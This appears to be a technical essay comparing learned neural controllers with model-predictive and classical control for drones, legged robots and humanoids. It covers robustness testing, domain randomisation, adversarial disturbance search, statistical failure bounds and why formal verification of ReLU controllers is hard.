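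If a plan uses full thrust, a drone that falls behind schedule can't catch up, and it may cut a corner and hit a gate while trying. A controller rewarded for progress doesn't have to follow a schedule. Reinforcement learning can use even less specific objectives. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) describes networks that were rewarded for winning a head-to-head race but not for flying fast, and that then flew physical drones without further training.

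If the network does better because of its objective, MPC should improve when given the same objective. Song and colleagues considered it impossible to use that objective with classic optimal control, because the solvers need a smoother one. Zhao, Guan and Li (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, avoided this problem by using a planner that needs no derivatives. At every step, the planner makes thousands of random changes to its previous plan, simulates each version, and averages them, giving much more weight to the good ones. On a small circular course, a physical drone using this planner and the gate objective took 6.56 seconds, close to a computed optimum of 6.33. Conventional contouring control on the same drone was faster, at 5.84 seconds, but passed through the gates less accurately. Zhao, Guan and Li did not fly a learned policy, so their result shows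 that MPC can use the network's objective but not whether it then performs as well as the network.

Optimal control has caught up in other ways. *MPCC++* (2024) added explicit safety constraints to contouring control and achieved lap times similar to the learned policy's. This took considerable engineering, including compensation for delays and for moments when the solver found no solution. *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (Zhao, Schlüter and colleagues, 2025) then used data from earlier laps to improve on an aggressively tuned MPCC++ by 6 per cent on a real drone. Because the two results came from different laboratories, they don't together show that optimal control beats the network.

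### Racing against champions

Networks have the better record against human pilots, but MPC comes close. In *On Your Own*, Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) flew an MPC drone against Minchan Kim, a world champion. On one track the drone averaged 4.65 seconds a lap and Kim 4.71, although the drone's average covers only 6 laps and Kim's covers 196. Kim's best lap was much faster, at 3.84 seconds against 4.40. On a second track, without external tracking equipment, Kim averaged 5.80 seconds and the drone 6.02. The drone's motors could produce thrust of about seven times its weight, but Bosello and colleagues planned its path using a limit of 3.8 times. This left the controller with spare thrust, which Song and colleagues' full-thrust trajectories did not.

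Song and colleagues' network had already beaten all three champions it raced in 2022. However, a motion-capture system gave the drone its exact position, while the pilots had to judge their drones' positions from video.

The strongest result for a network came at a public competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, where the organisers allowed only a single camera and motion sensors on board. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, describe the winning drone. One network finds the gates in the camera image, and a Kalman filter combines this with the motion sensors to estimate the drone's state. A second network, with only three layers of 64 units, turns the state into motor commands 500 times a second. It has no PD loops beneath it, and it runs on the drone's small flight-control processor. (Bosello and colleagues' drone also used neural networks to find the gates, but passed the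 estimated state to MPC.)

The drone knocked out three human world champions in a row. It finished the first two rounds in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the best human time in the tournament was 19.71. In the official results, none of its three opponents has a finishing time against it, and the drone has none for the final, which shows how close to the limit everyone was flying. Its designers had trained several networks with different compromises between speed and safety, and the most reliable, which took about 23 seconds, succeeded on 88 per cent of 43 flights. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, calls the win the first by an AI-controlled drone over a human pilot in an international competition.

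Bahnam and colleagues compared their drone with human pilots and other teams' drones, but not with a non-learned controller on the same hardware. Their results show that a very small network can fly at champion level, but not whether MPC could have done so on that drone. Human pilots can still beat autonomous drones. In January 2026 Kim beat one by five heats to four, according to *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026). The drone came from the institute where Bosello and colleagues work, but Dajani does not say whether its controller was learned.

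*Race to Recovery* (2026) ranks learned control as the strongest demonstrated approach to racing and drifting, ahead of human experts and the best MPC. The ranking is a fair summary of the records, but the evidence for a large gap between networks and MPC dates mostly from 2023, and well-engineered MPC has since narrowed that gap. The network's clearer advantages are that it needs less engineering around it and very little computation in flight.

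The main disadvantage of a learned racing policy is that it learns a particular course. Zhao, Guan and Li point out that racing policies overfit to the track they trained on, while MPC can fly a new one once given the gates' positions. Bosello and colleagues moved their drone to two other venues using 80 new images, adjusted camera settings and newly computed trajectories. Retraining is quick if the track is known in advance, since Song and colleagues' network took ten minutes to train, but it doesn't help with unexpected obstacles. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) reports that earlier learned policies for racing among obstacles either fitted one course or transferred poorly to real scenes.

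### Legged robots, humanoids and hands

Outside racing, networks have impressive results on hardware, but the evidence comparing them with non-learned controllers is much weaker. Zhang, Sorokin and colleagues (2026), in *Sumo*, describe reinforcement learning in simulation as particularly successful for legged robots on rough ground, and Song and colleagues call its performance there exceptional. Both summarize earlier work by other groups, and neither gives figures for a non-learned controller on the same ground. These accounts give good reason to believe that networks cope with rough terrain, but they don't measure how much better networks do than a planner like the one Bishop and colleagues ran on the Go2.

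Zhang and colleagues' experiments combine the two approaches. Their robot, a Spot with an arm, stood a fallen tyre upright, though the tyre was heavier than the robot can normally lift, and dragged a crowd barrier larger than itself. A network trained by reinforcement learning turns commands for the torso, arm and legs into joint commands 50 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. A planner that needs no training chooses the commands for the network by trying random sequences in a simulator, and updates the plan 20 times a second.

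The network makes the planner's search much easier. If the planner chose joint commands directly, most random sequences would make the simulated robot fall over, and comparing them would do little to improve the plan. With the network in the simulation, the robot stays up in far more sequences, and the planner has fewer numbers to choose. Running the network nearly doubles the computing time, from 22 to 43 milliseconds for 32 simulated sequences, but this still fits within the 50 milliseconds between plans. To handle a new object, the engineer changes the planner's object model or cost function without retraining anything. The non-learned method used for comparison was a planner without the network, tested in simulation.

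On humanoids, researchers now mostly compare networks with other networks. *LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested humanoids on 234 simulated household tasks, such as opening drawers and picking up and placing objects. Twelve learned policies turned camera images into commands, and a whole-body controller carried them out. All five of the testbed's whole-body controllers are learned. Several were built for *motion tracking*, which means making a robot follow a reference motion while it keeps its balance, as Xie and colleagues' policies did. Three of the twelve policies also ran on a physical robot, on three tasks, and ranked similarly there as in simulation. Because the study included no non-learned controller, its results can't show whether balance and tracking needed a network. The case for a network is stronger for the policies that issue the commands, since they work from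 camera images and have to combine skills, although their success rates fell on unfamiliar tasks and scenes.

The evidence on dexterous manipulation is similar. According to Zhang and colleagues, robots that manipulate objects successfully in the real world have so far mostly learned from human demonstrations, because objects vary too much in shape, weight and friction for a simulator to cover. They also note that planners based on random sampling now run fast enough to control dexterous hands. Both approaches are therefore feasible, but this evidence doesn't compare them on the same hand and task.

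### A test for deciding

An engineer can settle the question for a particular robot in five steps.

1. Before training anything, write down what the robot must achieve as a number, such as a maximum position error or the number of falls allowed in 100 runs.
2. Build the best non-learned controller available for that kind of robot. Let a search program tune it for that number, on the full range of tasks, with the same sensors and the same knowledge of the path ahead that a network would get. If it meets the requirement, stop here.
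3. If it falls short, find out why. Take two states in which the right commands are known and check whether their average would be right halfway between. If not, try an extra nonlinear input, a few matrices with a switching rule, or MPC. If the controller follows a plan, check that the plan leaves some thrust or torque in reserve.
4. If it still falls short, train a network with several seeds in a simulator that includes motor lag and torque limits. Then run both controllers on the physical robot under the same conditions.
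5. Choose the network only if it meets the requirement, the simpler controller doesn't, and the difference is worth the extra work of testing and verification.

The fourth step needs more runs than people usually expect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 85 and 50 per cent, the engineer needs about 27 runs with each controller. Detecting a difference between 95 and 90 per cent with the same probability takes about 435 runs with each.

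An engineer designing a drone for slow bridge inspections would probably stop at the second step, since a well-tuned geometric controller settles with less error than a network and better tolerates mistakes in the motor model. For a drone that must catch a ball with 0.8 seconds' notice, the engineer would continue past that step. Kunapuli and colleagues found that their network caught more than twice as many balls as the geometric controller, but they did not try MPC, so the engineer would still have to do that before choosing the network.

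## Testing a learned controller outside its training conditions

A network that outperforms the simpler controllers has done so only under the conditions its designers chose, so the engineer still has to find out where it stops working. It makes sense to start with tests that are easy to run in simulation and finish with those that can break a robot. In order, the tests cover new starting states, faulty sensors, pushes, changed mass and friction, and delay, followed by trials on the robot itself.

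At each step, finding the level of disturbance that makes the robot fail is more useful than recording a pass. The engineer raises the disturbance until the robot fails, then compares that limit with the disturbances the robot will meet at work. The quadrotor simulator in *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) has a built-in option that does this for wind and payload. A much simpler controller should go through the same tests, because comparing the two helps separate the network's weaknesses from the difficulty of the task.

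### Sine waves against networks

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, used about the simplest controller that can make a robot walk. Each joint follows a sine wave,

qᵢ = aᵢ·sin(θᵢ + φᵢ) + bᵢ,

where qᵢ is the target angle of joint i, and aᵢ, φᵢ and bᵢ set the size, timing and centre of its swing. The phase θᵢ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, so a leg can swing forward faster than it pushes back. A PD loop at each joint follows the target. Nothing in the formula depends on the robot's balance, speed or contact with the ground. A search program chose the numbers, about a dozen per robot.

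The table shows average scores over ten seeds, after a million steps of training.

| Task | Oscillators | Linear, ARS | PPO network | Soft actor-critic network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 356 | 267 | 334 | 240 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,538 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 2,195 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
| Walker2d | 1,508 | 444 | 1,817 | 3,192 |
| Ant | 1,235 | 1,241 | 796 | 4,514 |

The oscillators beat PPO on three of the five tasks. PPO's results for Hopper and Walker2d are identical, including their error margins, so one is probably a copying mistake. Soft actor-critic scored 2 to 4.5 times as much as the oscillators on every task except Swimmer, so an engineer would choose it based on these scores alone.

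### Starting states and sensors

The first test starts the robot in states that were not in its training, such as leaning, lying down or already moving. The robot may fall immediately, stand still, or recover into a worse gait, as the linear walker did when it had to get up from the floor, so the test should measure progress as well as falls. Starting states that cause failure can also be rare. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), a simulated quadrotor breaks its height limits from about 1.4 per cent of random starts, and a test with ten random starts would miss the failure 87 per cent of the time.

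Sensors come next. Raffin and colleagues took the trained policies and corrupted a single number in the observation. They added random noise to it, then fixed it at zero, then fixed it at five, as if the sensor had failed. Soft actor-critic's performance deteriorated rapidly. PPO and the linear policies held up better but also got worse. The oscillators lost nothing, because they don't read the observation. (Their PD loops do need the joint angles, but in the sample program that Raffin and colleagues published, these come straight from the simulator.)

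When they trained soft actor-critic again with noise on that sensor, the new network learned to ignore the sensor and coped well. So the robots could run without this reading, but the first network had come to depend on it, presumably because it was always accurate in training. An engineer can spot such a dependence in a gain matrix by looking at one column. A network's sensitivity changes with the state, so the engineer has to corrupt each sensor in turn and watch for a small fault that causes a large drop in performance.

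### Pushes, loads and delay

Raffin and colleagues also applied 5-newton pushes in random directions, about 50 times per episode. Of the disturbances they tested, only the pushes hurt the performance of the oscillators, which can't react to anything.

To compare controllers, a push test needs a common measure. *ADP* (2026) uses the largest impulse (force multiplied by duration) from which a humanoid still recovers in 80 per cent of trials, and averages this impulse over four directions. An average can hide a weak side, so the result for the worst direction is also worth recording. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot with pushes only from roughly ahead or behind, and sideways pushes then toppled it easily.

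When mass or friction changes, a robot's performance often declines gradually before it falls. The robot lags behind its commanded speed, drifts off its path or slips. In *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control*, a geometric controller followed its path less accurately as the payload grew, while two adaptive controllers kept a high success rate.

*Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) defines delay as the policy observing, at time t, the state s_{t−τ} from τ seconds earlier. The policy then corrects an error that has already changed, and the robot may begin to oscillate. In *Homeward* (2026), policies that controlled a simulated robot arm from camera images lost 15 to 48 percentage points when their observations were 0.25 seconds old, and they repeated motions the arm had already made.

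### Moving to the physical robot

Raffin and colleagues compared two controllers, a soft actor-critic network and a set of oscillators, on a cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs between its motors and limbs. They trained both in simulation to make the robot run fast, then ran each on the physical robot ten times. The network's speed fell from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04 on the physical robot. The oscillators' speed fell from 0.55 to 0.36, which was still the fastest walk recorded on that robot. The simulator left out the motors' dynamics, and the network's commands changed too quickly for real motors to follow. As a result, the robot jerked in place in a way that could have damaged it.

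The simulation results had therefore put the two controllers in the wrong order. But Raffin and colleagues deliberately trained without any of the usual precautions, such as varying the simulator during training or rewarding smooth commands. Penalties on jitter, like the one later used for Spot, address the fault seen here. The experiment shows what can happen without these precautions on one robot with one training method.

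In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) measured how large each disturbance had to be before the robot could no longer stay up for ten seconds. They ran the tests both in simulation and on a physical Laikago, another four-legged robot. The simulated figures are averages over three networks, while each physical figure comes from a single network.

| Largest disturbance survived | Trot, simulated | Trot, physical | Pace, simulated | Pace, physical |
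|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra mass | 9 kg | 10 kg | 20 kg | 8 kg |
| Delay | 17 ms | 16 ms | 17 ms | 16 ms |
| Uphill slope | 11° | 4° | 13° | 4° |
| Downhill slope | 6° | 6° | 11° | 6° |

The simulator predicted the delay limit almost exactly but greatly overestimated the robot's ability to walk uphill. Engineers should therefore check each kind of limit on hardware at least once before relying on simulated values.

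Four other designs failed on the physical Laikago. Two received no measurement of body velocity, and two had much stiffer joint loops. In simulation, some of them matched or beat the working policies on payload, delay or slopes. Only a steady sideways push separated all four from the working policies. The failed designs withstood 12 to 22 newtons, compared with 43 to 50 for the working ones. Four designs are too few to establish a rule, but this result is a good reason to include the push test.

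### Domain randomisation

The usual remedy for these failures is *domain randomisation*. For each training episode, the simulator draws new values for quantities such as mass, friction, delay and sensor noise, and training maximises the average reward over all the draws. The policy must then work on many slightly different simulated robots, and the designer hopes the real robot is similar enough to them.

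Randomising the simulator during training sometimes determines whether a policy works on a physical robot. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained a robot bicycle to ride mountain-bike trails. In an unvaried simulator, the policy trained without randomisation survived the hardest trails more often than the one trained with it (88 against 78 per cent). On the physical bicycle, policies trained without randomisation vibrated and fell at once. *GzDRL* (2026) similarly shows that training scores can be misleading. For a policy that balanced a pendulum on a simulated drone, randomisation lowered the training score from 428 to 398 but raised the score on 1,000 test episodes with altered masses and motors from 440 to 643.

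Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, tested several policies on a physical Unitree Go2. On a wet vinyl sheet, a policy trained with one fixed friction value fell in 3 of 10 trials, and one trained with varied friction never fell. If the two policies were equally good, a difference this large in the second one's favour would still occur about one time in ten. The result was much clearer on the side of a slope, where a policy trained without any randomisation fell in 9 of 10 trials despite walking well on flat ground. A policy trained on varied slopes either got across or stopped halfway, which a test that counted only falls would have missed. It may have stopped because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

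However, the Laikago, a four-legged robot, walked without randomisation in training. When Xie, Da and colleagues varied mass, inertia, joint stiffness and delay during training, its top speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second. Varying only the delay, by up to 20 milliseconds, raised the longest delay it could tolerate from 17 to 32 milliseconds, on the physical robot as well. The robot's actual delay was under 4 milliseconds, so it didn't need the extra tolerance.

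Tests on a small physical drone in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy...* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) explain much of the disagreement. With carefully measured parameters in the simulator, the drone strayed 2.8 centimetres from its path on average, and randomising the thrust by 30 per cent in training increased this error to 5.0 centimetres. Setting the simulated thrust 30 per cent too high raised the error to 10.7 centimetres, and randomisation brought it down to 3.5. With the simulated mass set 30 per cent too high, the drone failed with or without randomisation, even though the randomised range included the true mass. So an engineer should measure what can be measured, and randomise the quantities that are uncertain and have a large effect.

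Even with randomisation, performance degrades when payload or friction lies outside the training range, as Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Domain Randomization*. But performance doesn't always drop as soon as conditions leave that range. The network in *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) kept a drone on its path in winds of 10 metres per second, five times the strongest in training. In *RAPTOR* (2025), another network flew a physical drone with four different propellers, although in training all the propellers on each drone had behaved alike.

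### Searching for the worst case

Random tests rarely produce the sequence of small disturbances that would do the most damage, but a second network can learn to find it. Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train such an attacker, which chooses each disturbance based on the robot's state. It loses a point for every step the robot survives and gains points when the body tilts or shakes or the motors exceed their torque limits. Limits on the size of the disturbances and how fast they change keep them realistic.

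The first target was a simple walking network for a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Four standard push tests, with forces of up to 100 newtons, caused no falls in 1,000 trials. Within the same limits, the attacker toppled the robot every time. Shi and colleagues also invited 100 people with a background in robotics to push and steer the robot by joystick for five minutes each, and only three of them made it fall.

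The second target was much tougher. It was a network that had controlled a walking robot on underground courses in a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The attacker could alter the speed commands, add up to 3 degrees of error to the measured tilt, and apply up to 15 newtons to the feet. No single kind of disturbance made the robot fall, but any two together did. When Shi and colleagues used altered commands and tilt errors on the physical robot, it lost its balance with errors of up to 3 degrees but not with errors of up to 2, as in simulation. The danger is realistic because the robot's tilt estimate had been wrong by almost 3 degrees during ordinary walking on a flat floor.

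In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) used domain randomisation to train a controller for a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The controller succeeded in 94.4 per cent of runs under random disturbances, but in none when an attacker chose disturbances within the same limits. Training against the attacker raised the success rate under attack to 95.7 per cent. On the physical robot, the policy trained this way crossed slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass in 90 of 100 attempts, compared with 64 for the policy trained with randomisation alone.

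After each such repair, the engineer should train a new attacker. When Shi and colleagues hardened the simple ANYmal network against pushes from one side, a new attacker beat it by pushing from the other side as well. They also hardened the contest network, and a new attacker failed to beat it even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees.

Other controllers are vulnerable too. The same method toppled a simulated robot under model-predictive control. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026), an attacker learned when to block commands to a simulated quadrotor under LQR, which never failed when undisturbed. The attacker crashed the quadrotor in every episode, compared with 58 per cent for a simple blocking rule, but it blocked commands 91 per cent of the time, which is a large disturbance. The search does not always find a severe failure. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control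 of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), a learned controller was trained against errors in the aircraft model, and worst-case errors then raised its average maximum path error only from 6.5 to 8.0 metres.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) calls this kind of search *falsification*. One failing run proves that the controller can fail, but a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that there are none.

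### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a robot completes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Showing that a robot fails less than once in a thousand runs therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700, and if the engineer then changes the controller, the count starts again from zero. The controller must also be much better than the claim. One that really fails once in 3,000 runs has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure.

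At ten seconds each, 3,000 runs take a little over eight hours. But to show a rate below one failure per billion hours, the engineer needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 robots 342 years of continuous operation. Simulation is faster, but a single graphics card is still too slow. In 2020, Xie, Da and colleagues used one to simulate roughly 1,700 robot-hours in six to eight hours, and at that speed 3 billion hours would take more than a thousand years.

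*Importance sampling* can reduce the number of runs. In the method described in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), the tester samples dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use, then weights each failure by p(τ)/q(τ), its probability in use divided by its probability in the test. How many runs this saves depends on how well the tester guesses where the failures are. For the quadrotor with the height limits, a million samples gave an upper bound of 1.43 per cent with ordinary counting and 1.38 per cent with importance sampling.

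These bounds hold only for the conditions sampled. The attacker's success therefore doesn't contradict the 1,000 clean trials on ANYmal, because random pushes almost never form the sequence the attacker found.

Conditions can also change after the test. On 8 April, Jenelten and colleagues' bicycle covered a median of 77 metres on the lower part of a real trail before falling. Sixteen days later, the median was 25 metres. The trees had come into leaf, and the vision system marked more of the path as impassable. The median rose to 74 metres after retraining on new footage and a change in how the software filled gaps in its map.

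If the tests run in a simulator, the bound also depends on the simulator. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes walking policies trained in simulators that had learned from recordings of ANYmal. At most about one of 512 simulated episodes (0.2 per cent) ended in a fall, which would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.9 per cent. With ordinary physics, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. The recordings contained no falls, so the simulators had never learned to simulate them.

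## Why proofs about neural controllers are hard

A proof could rule out failures that tests missed, but proofs about neural controllers are hard to obtain. The network has a huge number of linear pieces, and methods that avoid checking every piece often give bounds too loose to use. The controller's commands also change the robot's state, which becomes the network's next input, so small effects can build up without limit. Engineers would also like to prove some properties that nobody has expressed mathematically. Linear controllers face several of these obstacles too.

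### One pass through the network

The simplest question, which leaves out the robot's motion, is whether any input in a given range can make the network's output exceed a limit. For example, a knee controller may have a rule that it must never command more than 30 newton-metres while the angle and speed are in their normal range.

When the on-off pattern of the ReLU units is fixed, the network is a linear law and the question is easy to answer. The readings that produce the pattern satisfy linear inequalities, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the largest command those readings can produce. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, which for two layers of 256 units is 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴.

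With few inputs, most of these patterns can't occur. For the balanced pole, each unit in the first layer switches along a straight line in the plane of lean and velocity, and 256 lines cut a plane into at most 32,897 pieces. The second layer can cut each piece into at most 32,897 smaller ones, for a total of at most about 1.1 billion. A computer can work through that many small linear programs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the number of pieces grows at most like n^(hd) for d inputs and h hidden layers of n units. With the humanoid's 348 inputs, this bound is far above 2⁵¹², so it doesn't help. The paper also proves, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic puzzles, that no general method can do much better than listing the pieces.

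### A network that encodes a logic puzzle

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced a solver for such questions. They also argued that the problem is *NP-complete*, meaning that a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes" answer and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with that property. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 28 November 2026) still described as unsolved.

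The argument turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make every clause true at once by choosing which letters are true. The network has one input per letter, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For this clause, the unit

max(0, 1 − A − B − (1 − C))

outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The network adds up these outputs, so its total can be zero only if the puzzle has a solution.

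However, a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, and setting every letter to ½ would "solve" any puzzle. Katz and colleagues added units that were meant to accept only values within a small distance ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that these units also accept 2ε, and replaced them with

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½),

which, for x between 0 and 1, reaches ½ only at the two ends. They repaired a second gap as well. Katz and colleagues had used the bad reading itself as the evidence to check, without showing that it could be written in a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange used the on-off pattern instead, from which a linear program can quickly find a bad reading.

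So the problem is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange proved that this holds even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. In another version of the proof, the weights take only three values, one of them zero. If the number of ReLUs is fixed in advance, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that adding a little random noise to a network's weights does not guarantee that the network becomes easy to verify. Noise does help with the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programs, which is fast in practice roughly because its very slow cases depend on delicate coincidences that noise would destroy. The proof encodes a puzzle with m clauses as a network whose largest output is at least m/60 above or below the safety limit. Adding random noise of about 0.0005 to every weight almost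 never changes the answer, because the margin grows with m at least as fast as the accumulated noise. An exact method that was fast on average over the noise, for every starting network, would therefore give a fast randomised method for all NP problems, which most researchers consider impossible. The theorem concerns the hardest starting networks and does not show that trained ones are usually hard.

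### How many pieces a trained policy crosses

Networks that control robots might be much simpler than these artificial ones. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) trained networks with 32 to 192 ReLUs on HalfCheetah and three other simulated robots. They joined each observation in an episode to the next with a straight line and counted how often the network switched from one linear piece to another along the way.

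The number of linear regions crossed along a path was roughly proportional to the number of units in the network. Along the path of the finished HalfCheetah policy, this number rose by only about 50 per cent during training. A random straight line through observation space crossed about one boundary per unit, so a network with 192 units changes its gains roughly 192 times along such a line, although 2¹⁹² on/off patterns of its units are conceivable.

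This result is encouraging, but it doesn't make a proof easy, because the pieces were counted only along a one-dimensional path. A proof has to cover a region around the robot's path, and HalfCheetah's observation has 17 dimensions. Earlier theory, which Cohan and colleagues cite, bounds the average number of pieces at the start of training by the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, which is about 10³⁹ for this network. The real number may be much smaller, but we can't tell how much from counts along a path.

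### What changes when the loop closes

An engineer working with a physical robot usually wants to know where the robot will go, not just what the network will command next. For example, they may want to know whether a humanoid's torso will ever drop below one metre.

For a fixed number of steps, a computer can chain together copies of the network with the plant's equations between them. One second of the humanoid's walking takes about 67 copies, one per command, and with 512 ReLUs each, they have 34,304 in total. If the plant's equations are also piecewise linear, the question is still answerable in principle, but the number of patterns, already enormous for one copy, is much larger.

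If there is no limit on how long the system runs, whether it can reach a given set of states is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every neural controller. Schilling and Zimmermann proved this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) by making the control loop simulate a computer.

Their computer is a *two-counter machine*, a program with numbered lines and two counters that hold whole numbers. A line can add one to a counter, subtract one unless the counter is already zero, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. The last line stops the program. This simple machine can carry out any computation, and mathematicians have known since the 1960s that no algorithm can tell, for every such program, whether it will stop.

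The plant's state is three numbers: the current line p and the counters c and d. The network has to compute their next values. In a simplified version of the construction, it recognises line 4 with

a = max(0, p − 3) − 2·max(0, p − 4) + max(0, p − 5),

which is 1 when p is 4 and 0 at every other whole number. If line 4 adds one to the first counter, the network adds a to both c and p. If line 4 instead means "jump to line 9 if c is zero", the network computes

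z = max(0, a − c),

which is 1 only if the program is on line 4 and c is zero. The next line is then p + a + 4z, which is 9 if c is zero and 5 otherwise.

If the network has a group of units like this for every line of the program, one pass through it carries out one step. The plant returns the command as the next state. If we call the final line the bad state, the loop reaches it exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could always answer the safety question could also tell whether any given program stops, and no algorithm can do that. Neither faster computers nor a proof that P equals NP would change this. Schilling and Zimmermann's proof needs only a network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and a single starting state.

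The theorem limits general algorithms, but engineers can still prove properties of particular controllers. For example, if a network outputs u = −0.5x for every state x, and the plant is x⁺ = x + u (where x⁺ is the next state), then x⁺ = 0.5x and the loop is stable. An engineer can also train a network together with a certificate, or prove safety only for the length of a ten-second manoeuvre. For plants that switch between linear laws, a step-by-step search will eventually find an unsafe state if the loop can reach one, but it may run forever if the controller is safe.

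The proof also depends on counters that can grow without limit, which no real computer has. A simulator that stores the humanoid's 45 positions and velocities as 32-bit numbers has at most 2¹⁴⁴⁰ states. A program could in principle check them all, but 2¹⁴⁴⁰ is too many for any physical computer to check.

### Bounds that grow while the robot settles

Practical methods compute a set that is guaranteed to contain every state the loop can reach, then check that it contains no bad states. This avoids listing every pattern, but if the set is much too large, the check can fail even when the robot is safe.

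With the controller u = −0.5x, the plant x⁺ = x + u halves x at each step. If x starts anywhere between −1 and 1, it lies within ±0.5 after one step. A program that bounds x and u separately and then adds the bounds gets ±1.5 instead, because x starts within ±1 and u within ±0.5.

| Step | True range of x | Range from separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 5 | ±0.031 | ±7.6 |
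| 10 | ±0.001 | ±57.7 |

The computed range contains every reachable state, so it is correct, but it is too wide to be useful. It allows for x = 1 together with u = 0.5, although the controller commands 0.5 only when x is −1. Simplifying x + u to 0.5x before computing bounds fixes this. For a network, this algebra works only within a single linear piece. If the set of states spans many pieces, the program usually replaces the network with a simpler formula and an allowance for error.

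Better formulas track much of the connection between state and command, but the error can still grow quickly. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two state variables, each starting in a range only 0.2 wide. The verification tool Polar replaced the network with a polynomial plus an error interval. This interval was ±0.98 at the third time step and ±4.47 at the fourth. The corresponding intervals for the plant's equations were only ±0.17 and ±0.46, so most of the error came from approximating the network. A wider set of states makes the polynomial fit worse, which makes the next set wider still. Tian and colleagues chose this example to motivate their own method, so it may be worse than typical.

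Cutting the starting set into small boxes gives tighter bounds, because the network is closer to linear on each box. With ten slices per variable, the pole needs 100 boxes, but the humanoid, with 45 positions and velocities, needs 10⁴⁵. A linear controller on the humanoid would have this problem too, because the robot's own equations are nonlinear.

### What nobody has written down

So far we have assumed that the plant's equations are known. For a walking robot, the equations for contact are the least reliable. Suppose a foot comes down at half a metre per second onto a floor whose height is uncertain by one centimetre. The landing time is then uncertain by 20 milliseconds, which is longer than the 15 milliseconds between the humanoid's commands. For at least one command, the leg may be carrying the robot or hanging free, and the proof has to cover both cases. Ten such footfalls allow 1,024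 combinations, without counting whether each foot slips.

An engineer can put some of this uncertainty into the model as a bounded disturbance. If x⁺ = 0.5x + w, and w is never larger than 0.1, then x settles to within 0.2 of the target. The proof is simple, but it depends on the 0.1 bound, which can only come from measurements. If the real disturbance reaches 0.3, the robot may stray by 0.6, even though the proof contains no mistake. The gap between model and machine can be large. The Laikago's simulator greatly overestimated the slopes that the robot could climb, and a proof about that simulator would have been just as wrong about the robot.

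Camera images raise a different problem, because engineers can't precisely state the property they want to prove. For a racing drone, they might want to prove that whenever a gate is three metres ahead, the network estimates its position to within ten centimetres. That requires a mathematical description of every image the camera could capture of a gate at that distance, in any light, against any background and with any amount of blur, and nobody has one. Engineers can state, and sometimes prove, that changing each pixel of one photograph by up to 1 per cent barely affects the estimate. But that proof doesn't cover a shadow across the gate, which changes many pixels by much more.

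Dividing the controller helps, as on Bahnam and colleagues' drone, where one network finds the gates and a second turns the estimated state into motor commands. The engineer can then state precise properties of the second network, provided that the error in the estimate stays within some bound, but that bound also has to come from testing.

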